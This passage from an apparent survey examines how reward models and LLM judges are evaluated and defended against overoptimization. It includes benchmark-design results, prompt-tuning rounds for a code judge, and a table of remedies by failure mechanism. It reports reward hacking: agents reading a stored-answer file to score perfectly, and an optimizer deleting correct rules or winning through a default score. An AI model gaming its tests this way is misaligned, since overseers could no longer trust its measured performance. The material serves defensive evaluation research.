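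Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked what kind of benchmark would predict better. They applied best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples to 14 reward models on mathematics problems, and fitted one curve f to true quality and another, g, to the score. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under f:

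γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f

They then tested 16 ways of building a benchmark from correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how much of the variation in γ each benchmark explained for one of their policies:

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One by a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| A person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
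| A person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| A person's solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics section. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by preferring short answers. The better designs remove such differences and compare one correct solution with many wrong ones, as best-of-n does.

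The design that best predicted γ was not the best predictor of reinforcement learning results. A design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ explained 74% of the variation in those results, while another explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as another case of Goodhart's law, since γ is itself a proxy that depends on the optimization method. Chance may also contribute, because picking the best of 16 designs by their fit to only 14 reward models favours designs that fit by luck.

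All of this evidence concerns reward models. For prompted judges, Wang's 12 pairs suggest that accuracy on the policy's own answers is a fairly good guide, while Liu's judges show that agreement with a stronger judge is a poor one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to predict performance after training, because a full training run for every candidate costs too much. For an LLM judge, a short trial run with an answer key is probably still the better test if the developer can afford one.

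### Fixed checks that overrule the judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi first tried to improve a judge through its prompt. The judge rated 54 code directories, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores over six rounds:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact agreement | Mean error (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
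| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscriptions left open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasoning before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice about what to value, but can't avoid a constraint on the order of its output. The evidence for this is thin. Agreement with the reference scores rose by five directories in the last round, and was only three directories higher with the final prompt than with the original. Each figure comes from a single run, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 directories. Still, putting the reasoning first takes little effort.

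Wahi's main remedy takes the final decision away from the judge. One model proposes an edit to an agent's instructions. Before any judge sees the edit, a program limits the number of changes and examples, searches for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the edited prompt still works and specifies the same output format. A second model then judges whether the edit is sound. The system applies the edit only if both approve. It then reruns the training cases and reverts the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

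In about 50 rounds of editing, the checks stopped 13 changes. Six had passed the program and the judging model but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to use files or commands, two contained too many examples, and one replaced an entire rubric with a placeholder.

The last of the 13 involved a test case that had been included by accident and was impossible to pass without cheating. Some agents found a file of stored answers and scored 47 out of 47, passing even that case. Agents with the same instructions but no file access scored 68.1%. Wahi now includes impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score warns of possible cheating.

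Rerunning the cases is the most informative of these checks, but it sometimes relies on an LLM judge. In the contract-review tests with free-form answers, the judge decides whether each case passes, so an edit that only makes answers look better to the judge would raise the pass rate and be kept. The rule also accepts any edit that does at least as well as the previous version on a small set of cases, so it is still subject to the winner's curse that Hu and Tang measured.

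The larger objection is that fixed checks cover only what somebody can state exactly. The editor's program can count words, confirm that each cited source exists and reject any mention of a car-sharing company, but it can't assess the quality of the argument. A writer can pass all three checks by citing real but irrelevant sources and describing the company without naming it.

Optimizers also exploit fixed rules. In an early prototype, the placeholder rubric won because the judge's answers became unreadable and the software silently replaced them with a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. In another case, a bug marked contracts without required tax clauses as acceptable, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match these labels. Wang and colleagues raise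 the same concern about training with answer checkers, which accept a correct final answer even if the policy guessed it and made up the reasoning.

Fixed checks are still the strongest remedy where they apply. A persuasive passage has no effect on an answer key, and Zhou's control run, which used an answer key, showed almost none of the inflation that the judge's verdicts produced. For an essay, fixed checks can protect the judging setup, such as the rubric and the judge's access to files, but the judge still has to assess quality.

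### All the remedies by mechanism

In this table, "Experiment" means at least one experiment on that kind of failure supports the entry, and "Theory" means only an argument or calculation does. Few experiments isolated a single mechanism, so some entries rely on the experiment that came closest.

| Remedy | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or finer scores | Helps (experiment) | No help (theory) | No help (experiment) | No help (experiment) |
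| Shrinking the winner's score | Corrects the estimate (experiment) | No help (theory) | No help (theory) | No help (theory) |
| Fewer samples or softer selection | No help (theory) | Helps if tuned on graded answers (experiment) | Untested | Helps if exploits are rare (theory) |
| Penalizing unfamiliar answers | No help (theory) | Helps (experiment) | Untested | Untested |
| Quantilization | No help (theory) | Limits harm (theory) | Little help if the feature is common (theory) | Limits rare exploits (theory) |
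| Refreshing the judge | No help (theory) | Helps (experiment) | Untested | Untested |
| Training the judge to ignore a feature | Untested | Untested | Helps in part (experiment) | Untested |
| Committing to an answer first | Untested | Untested | Helps if the judge can solve the task (experiment) | Helps if only final answers count (theory) |
| Adversarial training of the judge | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helps (experiment) |
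| Keeping the judge secret | No help (theory) | No help (theory) | No help (theory) | Helps against outsiders (theory), little against a policy in training (experiment) |
| Reading the top-scoring outputs | Reveals the shortfall if people grade them (theory) | Reveals it (theory) | Untested | Reveals it (experiment) |
| Panel of judges | Helps a little (experiment) | Helps with reward models (experiment) | Fails on shared preferences (experiment) | Fails on shared weaknesses (theory) |
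| KL penalty or early stopping | No help (theory) | Mixed (experiment) | Little help if the feature is common (theory) | Slows rare exploits (theory) |
| Gradient penalty | Untested | Helps at steep peaks (theory) | Untested | Helps with a small judge (experiment) |
| Larger or reasoning judge | Helps (experiment) | Delays the decline (experiment) | Helps in part (experiment) | Mixed (experiment) |
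| Reference answer for the judge | Helps (theory) | Untested | Not sufficient (experiment) | Not sufficient for a weak judge (experiment) |
| Debate | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helps in mathematics with a word limit (experiment) |
| Fixed checks | Help where quality is exactly checkable (theory) | Help where quality is exactly checkable (theory) | Help with an answer key (experiment) | Block the exploits they cover (experiment) |
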